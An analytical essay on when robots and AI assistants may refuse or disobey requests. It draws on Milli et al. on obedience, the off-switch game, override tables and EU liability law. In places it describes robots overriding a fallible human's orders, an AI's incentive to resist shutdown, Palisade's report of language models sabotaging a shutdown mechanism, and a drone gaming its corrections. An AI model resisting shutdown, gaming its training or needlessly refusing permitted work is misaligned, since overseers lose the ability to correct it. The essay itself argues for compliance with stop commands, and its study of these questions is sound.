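CUPE 4094, a Canadian union local, explains the rule on the grounds that neither the union nor the employer can be the final judge of whether an order broke the contract. The exceptions usually apply when a later complaint couldn't put things right, as with an injury. This explanation suits robots fairly well, because a robot can usually make up a lost half hour. If it can't, the manager can see from its log how much time was lost and give different instructions next time. So a robot that has only an efficiency reason against a manager's command should point out the inefficiency, comply and keep a record. When the loss can't be repaired, for example because a patient misses an operation, the robot usually has reasons beyond efficiency to refuse.

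### The case for refusing

The labour rule covers orders from management and leaves open what a robot owes a visitor. The best argument for letting efficiency outweigh a visitor's request has three premises:

1. People set the robot's goals.
2. The requester may have no authority to change those goals.
3. Complying with the request would set the goals back.

A robot can therefore sometimes refuse one person's request so that it can keep following another's instruction. The conflict is then between two people, and the robot sides with the one entitled to direct it. When the prankster in the park orders the caretaker robot to buy him a pizza, refusing lets the robot keep looking after the elderly woman as instructed, which also protects her safety.

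This argument also answers a worry raised by Slavkovik and colleagues, who suggest that a machine should first be safe, then further the goals people have set, and only then be efficient. Since a request also expresses something a person wants, that ranking seems to leave no room for efficiency to outweigh one. But a robot that is protecting another person's goal is not putting efficiency above human wishes. Their paper gives an example of a machine that does, a driverless car that runs a stop sign. When its passenger asks why, the car replies that "Driving is optimized for efficiency," without naming anyone whose instruction it was carrying out.

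Each premise can fail. The first is only partly true, because robots set many of their own subgoals. If the ward manager wants the ward clean by noon and the robot decides to mop the corridor before the bathrooms, a request that changes only that order doesn't conflict with anyone's instruction. The second premise doesn't show that the person who set the goal would want the robot to refuse. A hospital manager probably wants visitors to have somewhere to sit, and a robot that refused all their requests would serve her badly. The third fails if the robot's schedule leaves enough time for the errand.

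The argument fails completely when the requester and the goal-setter are the same person. Suppose a woman tells her robot to mop the kitchen and then asks it for a beer. Nobody else's instruction needs protecting, and her second instruction changes the first. A robot that refused the beer to finish the kitchen would be putting her earlier instruction ahead of her current one. It can remind her that her guests arrive at six and let her decide. The same applies to the robot that recharged instead of bringing its owner another beer.

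Mirsky connects disobedience with an agent's "persistent mission", the objectives it is inherently meant to achieve. In one example, a warehouse robot manages stock by itself inside a fenced area, and supervisors can override or redirect it. Its mission gives it a reason to refuse a delivery driver who wants help with his van, but not a supervisor who wants the shelves rearranged. Mirsky also describes a fully autonomous agent, which could disobey only by rejecting its mission altogether. The argument from protecting another person's instruction could not support that kind of disobedience.

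### When the person giving the order makes mistakes

A separate argument could justify refusing even the person who sets the robot's goals. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) shows that a robot can serve a fallible person better by not always following their literal orders.

In their model, a human and a robot want the same outcomes, but only the human knows exactly what she wants. Each possible action has features, such as how fast or how safe it is, and her preferences are a set of weights on those features. At each step she orders an action and the robot chooses what to do, learning about the weights from her orders. She is more likely to order an action the better it is for her, but she sometimes orders the wrong one. They define the robot's "autonomy advantage" Δ as the extra value it expects to achieve by using its own judgement:

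Δ = E[value of the robot's action − value of the ordered action]

For a robot that always obeys, Δ is zero, because its action is the ordered action. The best possible robot forms an average estimate of the human's weights from all her orders so far and takes the action that is best on that estimate. Milli and colleagues prove that its Δ is never negative, and that it obeys every order if and only if the human is perfectly rational. Its Δ can't be negative because always obeying, which gives a Δ of zero, is one of the policies open to it. If the human never makes mistakes, each order shows that no other action would have been better, so the robot has no reason to depart from it.

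Suppose, for example, that a man always wants the same drink, either tea or coffee, but presses the wrong button one time in ten. The robot starts with no idea which drink he prefers. He orders tea on nine mornings and coffee on the tenth. Each order for tea multiplies the odds that he prefers tea by nine, and the order for coffee divides them by nine. The odds in favour of tea are now 9⁸ to 1, or about 43 million to one, so the robot brings tea despite his order for coffee.

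The example also shows the problem with applying the result directly. The robot is almost certain only because its model assumes that the man's preference never changes, but he may simply have felt like coffee. Milli and colleagues likewise treat preferences as fixed, and their robot has no way to ask a question. A real robot could ask, "Coffee today?" When asking takes two seconds, the case for silently doing something else is weak.

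Another limit appeared in simulations with ten actions and ten features, where some robots had a model that left out features the human cared about. These robots obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Unnecessary features in the model did much less harm. They made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that always obeyed.

A serious problem with refusing requests on efficiency grounds is that a robot's schedule tends to record times, places and battery levels but not that a visitor is embarrassed, in pain or about to slip. A robot that judges requests by its schedule alone will therefore be too confident that they can wait.

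Milli and colleagues propose a partial remedy in which the robot uses the weights that best fit the orders instead of an average estimate. Such a robot should follow almost any first order, since a single order seldom gives it evidence of a mistake. The robot therefore obeys for a trial period, ten orders in their simulation, and checks how often it would have chosen the ordered action after seeing that order alone. If it often would not have, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In the simulation, this robot did better than one without the check when features were missing from its model, and equally well when none were.

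They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves which orders to follow, but err on the side of obedience until they have better models. Their argument also considers only one person, so it can't show that a robot should put a manager's schedule before a visitor's request.

### The spill in numbers

The visitor's case can be worked through with invented figures. A visitor with no authority over a cleaning robot asks it to clean up a spill. The detour would delay its other work and cost the staff 40 person-minutes, where a person-minute is one minute of one person's time. A second robot will arrive in 30 minutes with probability p, and otherwise in 90 minutes. Until someone mops the floor, people have to walk round the puddle, which costs 0.5 person-minutes for every minute of waiting. The expected cost of leaving the spill is:

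0.5 × [30p + 90(1 − p)] = 45 − 30p

If p is 0.9, leaving the spill loses 18 person-minutes and the detour loses 40, so the robot should refuse. The two losses are equal when p is 1/6, and below that the robot should make the detour. With these figures, it hardly matters if the robot has misjudged p, because even if the second robot were certain to be late, leaving the spill would lose 45 person-minutes, only 5 more than the detour.

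The robot makes a much more serious mistake if it wrongly assumes that someone will come within 90 minutes. If each robot leaves the spill to the other, it may stay there for the rest of an eight-hour shift. Replacing 90 minutes with 480 makes the expected cost 240 − 225p. The refusal is then justified only if p is above about 0.89, so a probability of 0.9 barely suffices. A promise to check the floor at a set time can keep the worst case near 90 minutes, and may do more to justify the refusal than a better estimate of p.

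Someone could also slip. Suppose the chance is 1 in 1,000 for each minute the floor stays wet, and the average fall leads to 2,000 person-minutes of treatment and lost work. Each minute of waiting then adds 2 person-minutes of expected harm. At p = 0.9 the expected wait is 36 minutes, so the slip risk adds 72 person-minutes, bringing the total to 90.

| Assumption | Expected cost of leaving the spill at p = 0.9 | Cost of the detour | When leaving the spill costs less |
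|---|---|---|---|
| Second robot comes in 30 or 90 minutes | 18 | 40 | p above 1/6 |
| Second robot comes in 30 minutes or nobody comes for 480 | 37.5 | 40 | p above about 0.89 |
| 30 or 90 minutes, with a risk of slipping | 90 | 40 | Never |

With the slip risk included, the robot should clean up the spill even if the second robot is certain to arrive in 30 minutes, because leaving it would still lose 75 person-minutes. The detour is as disruptive as before, and efficiency alone would still justify refusing, but safety is now the deciding reason. At p = 0.9, a chance of slipping of only about 1 in 3,000 per minute is enough to change the answer. A robot that can't tell whether the chance is nearer 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000 shouldn't rely on the calculation to refuse.

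The single total also doesn't show who bears each burden. Staff lose time to the detour, while visitors and patients walk round the puddle and may fall. A hospital could reasonably decide that no amount of staff time saved justifies a patient's broken hip, and require its robots to deal with slip hazards first. The figures for waiting and detours would then matter only for spills that endanger nobody.

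The calculation also applies only if the robot is free to weigh the request. If the ward manager had ordered it to clean up the spill, the decision would be hers. The robot could tell her that the detour will take up 40 person-minutes and that another robot is probably coming in half an hour, but it should go if she repeats the order.

### Commands to stop

The strongest objection to efficiency-based refusals concerns commands to stop. Stopping a robot always disrupts what it is doing, so if disruption is a reason to refuse, the robot has a reason to refuse every such command. That reason is strongest when the robot is pursuing a goal it rates very highly, which may be exactly when someone has noticed that the goal is wrong.

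The objection applies even if the robot has no desire to survive. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) cites Stephen Omohundro's argument that a machine will tend to preserve itself as a means to almost any goal, and Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." Researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people stop and correct it. *Corrigibility* (Soares et al., 2015) describes an early attempt to achieve this by adjusting the machine's goals so that it would accept being switched off but otherwise behave normally. According to *The Off-Switch Game*, the best result of that approach was a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

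Their own proposal is to make the robot uncertain about what the human wants. In their game, the robot has an action in mind that is worth U to the human, and the robot doesn't know U. It can act at once, switch itself off for a value of zero, or announce its plan and wait while the human decides whether to switch it off. Its incentive to wait is:

E[π(U) · U] − max{E[U], 0}

Here π(U) is the probability that the human lets the robot go ahead. Suppose the robot thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the action is worth 10 to the human and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. A rational human would allow the action only if it is worth 10, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average, and the incentive to wait is 8 − 4 = 4. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that with a rational human this incentive is never negative, and that it is positive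 whenever the robot thinks the action could either help or harm the human. The robot accepts the off switch because the human's decision to press it is evidence that the action is bad.

This result depends on the human being a good judge. If the human in the example makes the wrong choice a fraction e of the time, waiting is worth 8 − 12e, and the robot does better by acting at once when e is above one third. If the robot is certain about U, any chance of human error removes its incentive to wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler a big red off switch.

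*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that making a robot more uncertain does not simply solve the problem, because a robot that is too unsure of what its user wants will ask so often that it is too inefficient to be useful. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treats the human's decision as a message to the robot and finds that the human has no incentive to lie. The exception for a confident robot and a fallible human is troubling when efficiency is at stake, because a cleaning robot may be nearly certain that cleaning is worthwhile and will have records of people interrupting it for poor reasons. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some language models had sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in tests instead of letting it end their task.

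The objection therefore succeeds for commands to stop. A robot should not weigh efficiency at all when someone entitled to stop it tells it to stop. Raz thinks commands from an authority work this way. Agency law has a similar rule in section 3.10 of the Restatement. A principal can ordinarily withdraw an agent's authority despite any earlier agreement between them, and the withdrawal takes effect once the agent has notice of it. The same should hold for corrections, such as a ward manager's instruction to put bathrooms before corridors from now on.

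Safety can still affect how the robot stops. A care robot that is lifting a patient should lower her first, and a car on a motorway should pull over before it halts. In both cases, the robot delays stopping to protect people rather than to finish its work.

It is less obvious who should be able to stop a robot. Factory machines commonly have emergency buttons that anyone nearby can press, and a robot that moves among people needs something similar, even though a prankster could then delay a delivery. But ending the robot's job for the day can be left to its operators.

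The objection doesn't apply to every request that interrupts a robot. A visitor who asks for a chair wants the robot to do more work, not to stop, and several other people may want it to do something else. If the robot declines to fetch the chair, people can still halt it. "Stop mopping and fetch me a chair" combines the two kinds of request, and a robot can halt at once and then decide whether to fetch the chair.

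### What two AI companies tell their models

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published a document on how their language models should behave. Both documents are more about software assistants than robots, but these assistants also serve several people at once.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) allows an assistant to pursue only goals that follow from the document and the instructions that apply to it. The assistant may not adopt other goals, such as preserving itself, avoiding shutdown or gathering resources, as ends in themselves. The document ranks OpenAI's own rules first, then the instructions of the developer who builds a product on the model, then those of the user.

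*Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic published in January 2026 for its Claude models, lets the model decline tasks that it judges sufficiently unethical, as a conscientious objector. The model may say that it disagrees with being stopped or paused by those entitled to do so, but it may not resist. It also may not secretly put less effort into a task it has accepted. When it won't help with something, it should tell the user so that they can look elsewhere.

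These documents give little support to a machine that refuses a request because it has something better to do. They do recognise conflicts between whoever sets the machine's goal and whoever makes the request. A company with an airline-booking assistant can tell it to stick to bookings, and the assistant may then turn down a customer who wants help with an essay. That refusal closely resembles the cleaning robot's, because the assistant is following an instruction the customer has no authority to change, not pursuing a goal of its own.

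### The conditions that remain

An efficiency-based refusal seems legitimate if all of the following hold:

- **Someone else's goal is at stake.** A person other than the requester set it and would still want it pursued in the present circumstances. A timetable that the robot made for its own convenience isn't enough.
- **The requester can't change that goal.** If the requester can, the robot may describe the cost of complying, but the decision belongs to the requester.
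- **The request is not a command to stop or a correction** from someone entitled to give it.
- **Refusing costs less than complying**, counting the costs to the requester and to bystanders, and allowing for the chance that nobody else will do the job.
- **No norm requires the robot to comply.** A slip hazard or a medical emergency can defeat the refusal however full the schedule is.

The cleaning robot meets these conditions if a visitor asks it to clean up a harmless spill and another robot has confirmed that it is on its way. It fails the last condition if the spill is at the top of the stairs. The recharging robot fails the second condition. People will sometimes disagree about whether a requester can change the robot's goals, and the robot may be wrong about it.

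## Who may overrule a refusal

A robot can refuse for a legitimate kind of reason and still have its facts wrong, for example because the cleaning schedule has changed or the ban on U-turns ended at eight. Slavkovik and colleagues think it is irresponsible to build machines that can refuse requests unless people have the last word in at least some situations. In their scheme, whether a user may override a refusal depends on the robot's reason for it.

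### The override table

| The robot's reason for refusing | May the user override it? |
|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| Danger to the user | Yes |
| Danger to the environment | No |
| Danger to the machine | In an emergency |
| The task is unethical | Yes |
| The task is antisocial | Yes |
| The task is illegal | Yes |
| Efficiency | In an emergency |

When a robot refuses because a task is impossible, such as making a sandwich in an empty kitchen, nobody can overrule the refusal. "Environment" covers the people and things around the robot, such as workers near an industrial machine. Slavkovik and colleagues don't define an emergency or say who decides that there is one, so two rows of the table are incomplete.

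A user may override a refusal that protects only the user, since people can accept risks to themselves. The paper's example is a surgeon who judges a risky approach necessary when a medical robot refuses it. The example fits poorly because the patient bears the risk, and the surgeon can accept it only if the patient has agreed.

Slavkovik and colleagues write that a human should have no choice when complying would directly cause serious harm to the user or someone else, and they include the robot guide dog among these cases. But the blind owner is the user, so under the table he could make the robot walk in front of a car. Perhaps the difference is that he doesn't know about the car, and a person can't accept a risk without knowing about it. The robot could tell him if it had time, but if the car is a second away, it should stay where it is.

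### What the robot and the user each have to provide

Slavkovik and colleagues propose two channels of communication. The robot uses one to justify its refusal. If the task isn't feasible, it reports what it tried and observed, for instance that it opened the fridge and both cupboards and found no food. If the task is dangerous, it provides a safety analysis. For the other refusals, it gives the norm and the reasons behind it, or the responsibilities it ranked above the request.

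Through the other channel, the user shows that they have the authority to override the robot and agrees to assume liability. That is enough when the refusal concerns safety or efficiency, but when it concerns a norm, the user must also contest it in a dialogue with the robot. Slavkovik and colleagues do not specify what has to happen before the dialogue can end.

In such a dialogue, the passenger might show that the ban on U-turns doesn't apply at this hour. The robot then has no reason left to refuse, so the passenger overrides nothing and there is no violation for anyone to be liable for. If the passenger instead accepts that the turn is illegal but insists on it anyway, the passenger is overriding a norm.

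In the paper's outline of how a request proceeds, an override makes the robot deliberate again rather than comply automatically. This gives it a chance to notice a new danger, but the designer has to decide when deliberation stops, or the robot could keep refusing indefinitely. The robot also has to know who is giving the order. Slavkovik and colleagues say that security needs special attention but don't propose a way to stop an impostor from using the second channel.

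### Illegal acts and unscheduled cleaning

According to the table, a user may, after a dialogue, override the assistant bot's refusal to write phishing emails even when there is no emergency, but may override a refusal to clean up a spill ahead of schedule only in an emergency.

Slavkovik and colleagues rank six examples by how acceptable it is for a person to disagree with the refusal, from the hospital U-turn (least acceptable) to the cleaning robot's "not my job" (most acceptable). Yet the hospital passenger is the only person in the examples who forces a robot to comply. Reversing the order doesn't solve the problem, because it would then be more acceptable to dispute the refusal to write phishing emails than the refusal to bring an alcoholic a beer, even though the emails harm strangers and the beer harms mainly the drinker.

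A strict rule on efficiency would stop visitors from sending the robot on errands all day, but so would checking who is giving the order. In a real emergency, a duty to help will usually require the robot to comply, no matter who reports the emergency.

In the table, the conditions for overriding a refusal also depend on how the robot labels its reason. A taxi that refuses to go off-road could say that the trip would endanger the machine, and the passenger could then override it only in an emergency. If the taxi instead described the same damage to the machine as unlawful damage to the company's property, the passenger would not need an emergency to override it.

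### People who cannot consent

Slavkovik and colleagues rule out overrides that endanger the environment because nearby workers, unlike an operator, cannot consent to the risk or override it. The victims of a phishing campaign can't consent either, since the emails work only on people who don't realize they are being deceived. But the table permits the override in that case because the bot's reason for refusing is that phishing is unethical or illegal.

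The reason that Slavkovik and colleagues give applies to phishing as well as to bodily injury, although engineers often use "safety" to refer only to injury. Neither a worker beside a robot arm nor a pensioner who opens a fraudulent email has agreed to anything, and losing one's savings can be worse than a bruise.

If overruling a refusal depends on consent, the table should sort norm-based refusals by whom the norm protects. The owner could then override the refusal to bring him a beer, because the risk is mostly his, and a taxi company could override a refusal to damage its own car. No user could override a refusal to defraud strangers. The table treats the illegal U-turn on the empty street the same as phishing, but if the street really is empty, there is nobody nearby whose consent is missing.

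However, consent can't be the only test. The hospital U-turn exposes other road users to a small risk they haven't agreed to, and most people would accept that risk to save a life. The size of the risk and the harm the act prevents also have to count.

### Machines as tools

The general argument for letting people override norm-based refusals starts from the assumption that machines, even autonomous ones, are primarily tools that extend a person's will. Slavkovik and colleagues conclude that a person should be able to require a machine to violate a norm, provided the person understands that the violation will occur and assumes liability for it.

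Letting the user overrule a refusal is attractive in some cases. People sometimes have good reasons to break a rule, and a machine may fail to recognise those reasons. If the user makes the final decision, a human has made the moral judgement and others know whom to blame.

But the assumption that operators may override a tool's refusal would also let them override a robot arm's refusal to endanger workers, since the arm is as much a tool as a phishing bot. Ordinary tools also have limits that their users can't waive. Many colour photocopiers, for example, won't copy banknotes even if the customer offers to take the blame.

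If a robot is a tool, it can also be unclear whose will it extends. A passenger in a driverless taxi has paid for a journey in a car that belongs to someone else. A human driver could still refuse a request if the passenger pleaded and offered to pay any fine. If the taxi is a tool, it is the company's tool, and the company has a better claim to override it than the passenger does.

The comparison is weakest for phishing. A bot that writes and sends thousands of convincing emails supplies skill and labour that a fraudster might otherwise have needed from other people who could have refused. O'Keefe and colleagues, who want AI agents to refuse illegal orders even from the person they serve, would presumably reject the override for this reason.

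### What accepting liability can change

A promise to accept liability would hardly protect phishing victims, because someone who commits fraud under a false name loses nothing by making it. If the user is honest, the effect of the promise depends on who has the claim.

The promise can work fairly well between the user and the company. A passenger who wants to go off-road can agree to pay for damage to the taxi, much as people do when they hire a car. But the agreement binds only the people who made it, so a cyclist injured by a forced U-turn can still sue anyone the law makes liable.

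An agreement cannot transfer criminal liability. A user who orders phishing emails is guilty because of what the user did and intended, with or without a promise to the bot. The company might also be guilty if it knew what the emails were for, and the user's promise would not clear it. Micallef Grimaud (2026), in *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*, observes that in Maltese law the need for criminal intent makes it hard to establish responsibility for a criminal act caused by an AI system. He distinguishes people who act in good faith from those who use AI to harm others intentionally. An override could help a court make that distinction, because a user who insisted after the robot said the act was illegal will find it hard to claim ignorance. The promise is then evidence of what the user knew.

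A regulator may also ignore a passenger's promise to pay the fine. When police in California issue a notice of noncompliance to the maker of a driverless car, the state's Department of Motor Vehicles reviews the incident and decides what the maker has to fix. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Robotaxis that violate California rules of the road will soon be ticketed* (2026), a department spokesman called the manufacturer "the entity responsible for correcting the behavior". If the maker can't fix the problem or the violations continue, the department may restrict or suspend its permit. A company could therefore put its permit at risk if its passengers kept forcing illegal turns, even if every passenger had agreed to pay the fine.

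### The maker's liability in the European Union

The revised Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853*, limits how far a promise can protect a manufacturer from liability. It makes manufacturers liable for damage that defective products, including software, cause to people, even if the manufacturer wasn't careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

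Three of its rules bear directly on overrides:

- **Contracts.** A contract cannot limit or exclude the manufacturer's liability to the injured person (Article 15).
- **Third parties.** The manufacturer's liability does not shrink because someone else's act also contributed to the damage (Article 13(1)).
- **The injured person's fault.** A court may reduce or disallow the claim if the injured person was also at fault (Article 13(2)).

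Suppose a passenger forces a car to make a U-turn, and it hits a cyclist because its sensors are defective. If the cyclist's losses are €100,000, the manufacturer owes her the full amount, because the passenger is a third party to her claim. If the passenger promised to cover such losses, the manufacturer may try to recover the money, but a passenger with €5,000 in the bank can't pay much of it. If the passenger is hurt instead, a court might reduce the passenger's claim because forcing the turn was a fault, so the promise would add little.

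If nothing is wrong with the car, the manufacturer isn't liable under the directive, and the cyclist has to rely on other law. But the override could be the defect. Courts have to consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product, and a maker that installs an override can hardly call its use unforeseeable. A car that lets a passenger force it into traffic it has detected may well be defective, but one that still checks for traffic before making a forced turn probably isn't, at least for that reason. If the defect resulted from complying with a law that required a particular override, the maker would have a defence under Article 11.

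Someone who alters the robot can also be liable. A company that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then sells it or puts it into service, counts as a manufacturer. Removing a robot's ability to refuse dangerous requests could qualify as a substantial modification if the change increased the risk and the original maker hadn't foreseen it. Overriding a single refusal wouldn't qualify, because it doesn't change the product.

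The directive would do little for phishing victims. It covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of data that people don't use professionally, but it doesn't list purely financial loss. A separate AI Liability Directive might have helped fill some of the gaps. But as Micallef Grimaud recounts, the European Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, and national law still largely governs other liability for AI.

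In December 2026 the new rules are starting to apply, but unevenly. They cover products that go on the market or into service after 8 December 2026, and member states had until 9 December to write them into national law. Less than four months before that deadline, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) counted only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania as finished. Germany followed on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Ireland's government said it would meet the deadline, but Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on 4 December that it had not yet published a draft law. A directive generally binds companies only through national law, so victims in late countries may have to rely on the old rules for a while.

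A cleaning robot that a hospital bought in 2025 also stays under the old rules, although Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new ones. The United Kingdom has not changed its rules yet. Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026) describes a Law Commission proposal, open for consultation until 14 January 2027, to extend strict product liability to software and AI.

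### The forced U-turn

The passenger who needs to get to a hospital must show authority, accept liability and contest the norm in a dialogue to override the taxi's refusal to make an illegal U-turn. The scheme therefore requires a conversation when time is shortest.

The best thing the passenger can do in that conversation is describe the emergency. If necessity makes the turn lawful, the passenger has nothing to override. If the law makes no exception, the table permits the passenger to insist and override the refusal, but not to force the taxi into an oncoming car, because that would endanger other people. A taxi that makes the turn should still wait for a gap in the traffic.

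The passenger's authority and consent are both doubtful. Nothing in the example gives a passenger the right to make the taxi break its company's rules. Someone with chest pains who says "yes, I accept liability" has barely thought about it, so a court might well decline to enforce the promise.

A person at the taxi company is better placed to decide, because they can hear the passenger, look through the car's cameras and call the hospital. California's new rules set standards for remote staff and, the Los Angeles Times reports, require two-way communication links with a 30-second response time. The rules also cover access to manual override systems as part of plans for dealing with first responders. Local emergency officials can order a fleet out of an area within two minutes. A passenger could use a similar link to reach the company. If nobody answers, the case for letting the passenger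 decide is much stronger.

The company should be responsible for a turn its own employee approves. If the passenger lied about the emergency, the company could reasonably try to recover its costs from the passenger.

### The cleaning robot

According to the table, a user may override the cleaning robot's refusal only in an emergency. The user must show authority and accept liability, but no dialogue is necessary.

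The rule is too strict for the ward manager. She can change the schedule even when there is no emergency, and needs only to show who she is. Asking her to accept personal liability would also be odd, because employers generally answer for what their staff do at work. If the detour delays a treatment room, the hospital has to deal with the patient, and the manager has to explain her decision to the hospital.

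If a visitor reports that the spill is at the top of the stairs, the robot should check, or go at once if it can't check quickly. It shouldn't ask the visitor to accept liability, because people who have to take on a legal risk to report a hazard may walk past it.

| | Hospital U-turn | Spill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may override under the scheme | An authorised user | An authorised user, in an emergency |
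| What the user must show | Authority and acceptance of liability, after a dialogue about the norm | Authority and acceptance of liability |
| Who is better placed to decide | The taxi company's staff, or the passenger if nobody answers | The ward manager at any time |
| What that person should have to show | Evidence of an emergency | Identity |
| Who answers for the result | Mainly the company, and the passenger for a false claim of emergency | The hospital |
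| When the maker is liable as well | If a defect in the taxi injures someone | If a defect in the robot injures someone |

In both cases the robot should record its reason for refusing, who overrode it and what that person said. The record may be used as evidence in court. Under the European Union's directive, a court can order a manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence once the injured person has made a plausible claim. If the manufacturer fails to comply, the court has to presume that the product was defective, though the manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Germany has extended disclosure to third parties, as A&O Shearman reports, so a court there could also ask for records from a software supplier that isn't a party to the case.

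## How the two kinds of reason are built into a machine

A robot can record why it refused a request only if its software produces a reason. Slavkovik and colleagues sketch a way to produce one, in which the robot checks whether the request is feasible, whether it is safe, whether it violates a norm, and whether carrying it out would be efficient. They leave the full design to future work.

### Four checks in sequence

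If a request fails a check, the robot refuses it and gives the evidence that Slavkovik and colleagues require for that kind of refusal. The middle column of the table lists what the robot would need to know to produce this evidence.

| Check | What the robot needs to know | What it returns if the request fails |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible | Its abilities, its battery level, the state of the room | A record of what it tried and observed |
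| Safe | Likely effects on the user, the surroundings and itself | A safety analysis |
| Normative | The norms in force, with their conditions and exceptions | The norm that complying would violate, and the reasons for that norm |
| Efficient | Its current task, its schedule, other agents' responsibilities | The responsibilities that rank above the request |

A robot considers efficiency only for requests that have passed the norm check, so it never weighs saving time against breaking the law. A request for phishing emails fails the norm check, so the robot refuses regardless of what it later learns about its schedule.

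The order of the four checks can change the reason a robot gives for refusing. If every check gives a yes or no, the order doesn't change which requests the robot refuses, because a request has to pass all four. Suppose someone asks a busy bot for phishing emails. If the bot checks efficiency first, it answers that it is busy, and the user comes back in an hour. In the scheme of Slavkovik and colleagues, who may overrule a refusal depends on the reason for it, so the order can affect that too.

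Checking feasibility first is risky if the robot does so by attempting the task. Slavkovik and colleagues allow for an agent that attempts a task and fails, and Briggs and Scheutz's tabletop robot detected no support ahead only after it had started its walking routine. Opening an empty fridge to look for food does no harm, but a bot that sends a phishing email to find out whether it can has already done what the norm check should prevent. A feasibility check that involves acting should therefore come after the safety and norm checks.

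The norm check should also detect norms that require the requested action. As sketched, it detects only those that forbid the action. If a visitor reports a spill at the top of the stairs, mopping it up is feasible, safe and lawful, so the request reaches the efficiency check, and the robot could refuse because its schedule is full. The norm check should classify the action as forbidden, required or merely permitted, and the robot should consider efficiency only in the last case.

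### Deciding when to check

Since checking every request costs time, Slavkovik and colleagues describe three designs that limit how often a machine does it.

A "deliberately non-compliant" machine has a fixed list of requests it always refuses. The list can specify contexts, kinds of task or kinds of user. For example, the machine might refuse any request made in an unsafe environment or any task that needs private information. This is simple to build, and the designer can prepare the justification for each entry in advance. But the machine carries out anything its designer forgot to list, and it refuses listed requests even when they are harmless.

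A "predictably non-compliant" machine starts its checks when a threshold is reached, for instance when a request would interrupt a task, when the battery is low, or when the request raises a concern about norms. The thresholds can depend on experience. For example, a driverless car might stop letting people take the wheel at night after too many nighttime accidents with people driving.

The third design learns when to check. The machine starts by checking a random selection of requests, looks for patterns in the ones it has reason to refuse, and builds its own list from them. This is risky early on, because the machine carries out whatever it doesn't select. If it checks one request in ten, it will on average carry out nine harmful requests of a given kind before it checks the first. It could also learn to discriminate against a whole group of users because of a few bad requests.

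How much time these designs save depends on how long a check takes. If a hospital robot receives 200 requests a day and a full check takes two seconds, checking them all takes less than seven minutes a day. If a check that finds a problem saves an hour of staff time on average, checking is worthwhile as long as more than one request in 1,800 has a problem. Skipping checks makes more sense for software that handles thousands of small requests an hour, or when a two-second delay matters.

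Skipping the norm check to save time also undermines the sequence, because efficiency, which is supposed to come last, then determines whether the robot considers norms at all. Quickly screening every request for possible norm violations, and analyzing more slowly those that raise a concern, would reduce this problem. The efficiency check can safely wait until a request would interrupt something.

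### A rule as a constraint or a penalty

A designer can build the ban on illegal U-turns into a taxi as a constraint or as a penalty. A constraint removes the turn from the taxi's options before it compares them. A penalty leaves the turn among the options but attaches a cost to it. If that cost is the legal fine, the taxi chooses the action with the highest value of

U − pF

where U is the gain from the action, F is the fine, and p is the chance that someone detects the violation.

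Suppose the turn saves time worth 6, the fine is 100, and driving on lawfully is worth 0. In the last row of the table, a passenger's life also depends on reaching a hospital, which raises the gain to 500.

| Situation | Value of the turn | Taxi with the penalty | Taxi with the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Busy street, p = 0.10 | 6 − 10 = −4 | Refuses | Refuses |
| Empty street, p = 0.01 | 6 − 1 = 5 | Turns | Refuses |
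| Hospital trip, p = 1 | 500 − 100 = 400 | Turns | Refuses |

On the busy street the two taxis behave the same way, so a test there would not show which design the maker had used. The taxi with the penalty refuses whenever p is above 0.06. At p = 0.01, the fine would have to exceed 600 to make it refuse.

A passenger who points out that there are no cameras gives this taxi a good reason to turn, because p is lower than the taxi's estimate. If the passenger also offers to pay the fine, and the taxi counts only its owner's costs, F falls to zero and the taxi will turn even in front of a police car.

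The taxi's refusal on the busy street is therefore efficiency-based, although it looks norm-based. The taxi may announce that the turn is illegal, but it refuses because the turn's drawbacks outweigh its benefits. It would refuse a toll road for the same reason if the toll were 10 and the time saved were worth 6. When it turns on the empty street, it commits what Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues call direct disobedience.

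Lemley and Casey (2019), in *Remedies for Robots*, explain why designers might build machines this way. A sanction deters a robot only if someone has included it in the robot's calculation of risks and rewards. The robot then treats the sanction as one more risk to weigh against the rewards. Casey (2017), in *Amoral Machines*, compares manufacturers to the judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's "bad man", who cares nothing for ethics but wants to avoid what the courts can do to him. Casey thinks debates about robot morality neglect the legal incentives that shape how profit-maximising firms behave.

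A sanction can also teach a machine something its designers never intended. Lemley and Casey describe engineers who were training a drone to stay inside a circle and fly towards the centre. To correct the drone when it left the circle, they switched it off and carried it back in. The drone learned that when it was far from the centre, the best way to get there was to fly out of the circle and be carried back.

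A designer can instead make the taxi subtract 100 for every illegal turn, whether or not anyone sees it. This taxi refuses on both the busy and the empty street, but still makes the turn for the hospital trip. Its refusals are closer to norm-based ones, because the penalty represents the importance of the rule instead of what the owner is likely to pay. But a large enough gain can still outweigh the penalty, and if the designer counts a rich passenger's impatience as a large gain, the taxi can break the law more often for that passenger than for others.

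### Tesla's rolling stops

Tesla designed its "assertive" driving mode to make rolling stops, which break a traffic rule. Singh and Singh cite this as an example of how designers may build agents to skirt the law, and they expect similar cases in algorithmic trading and loan assessment.

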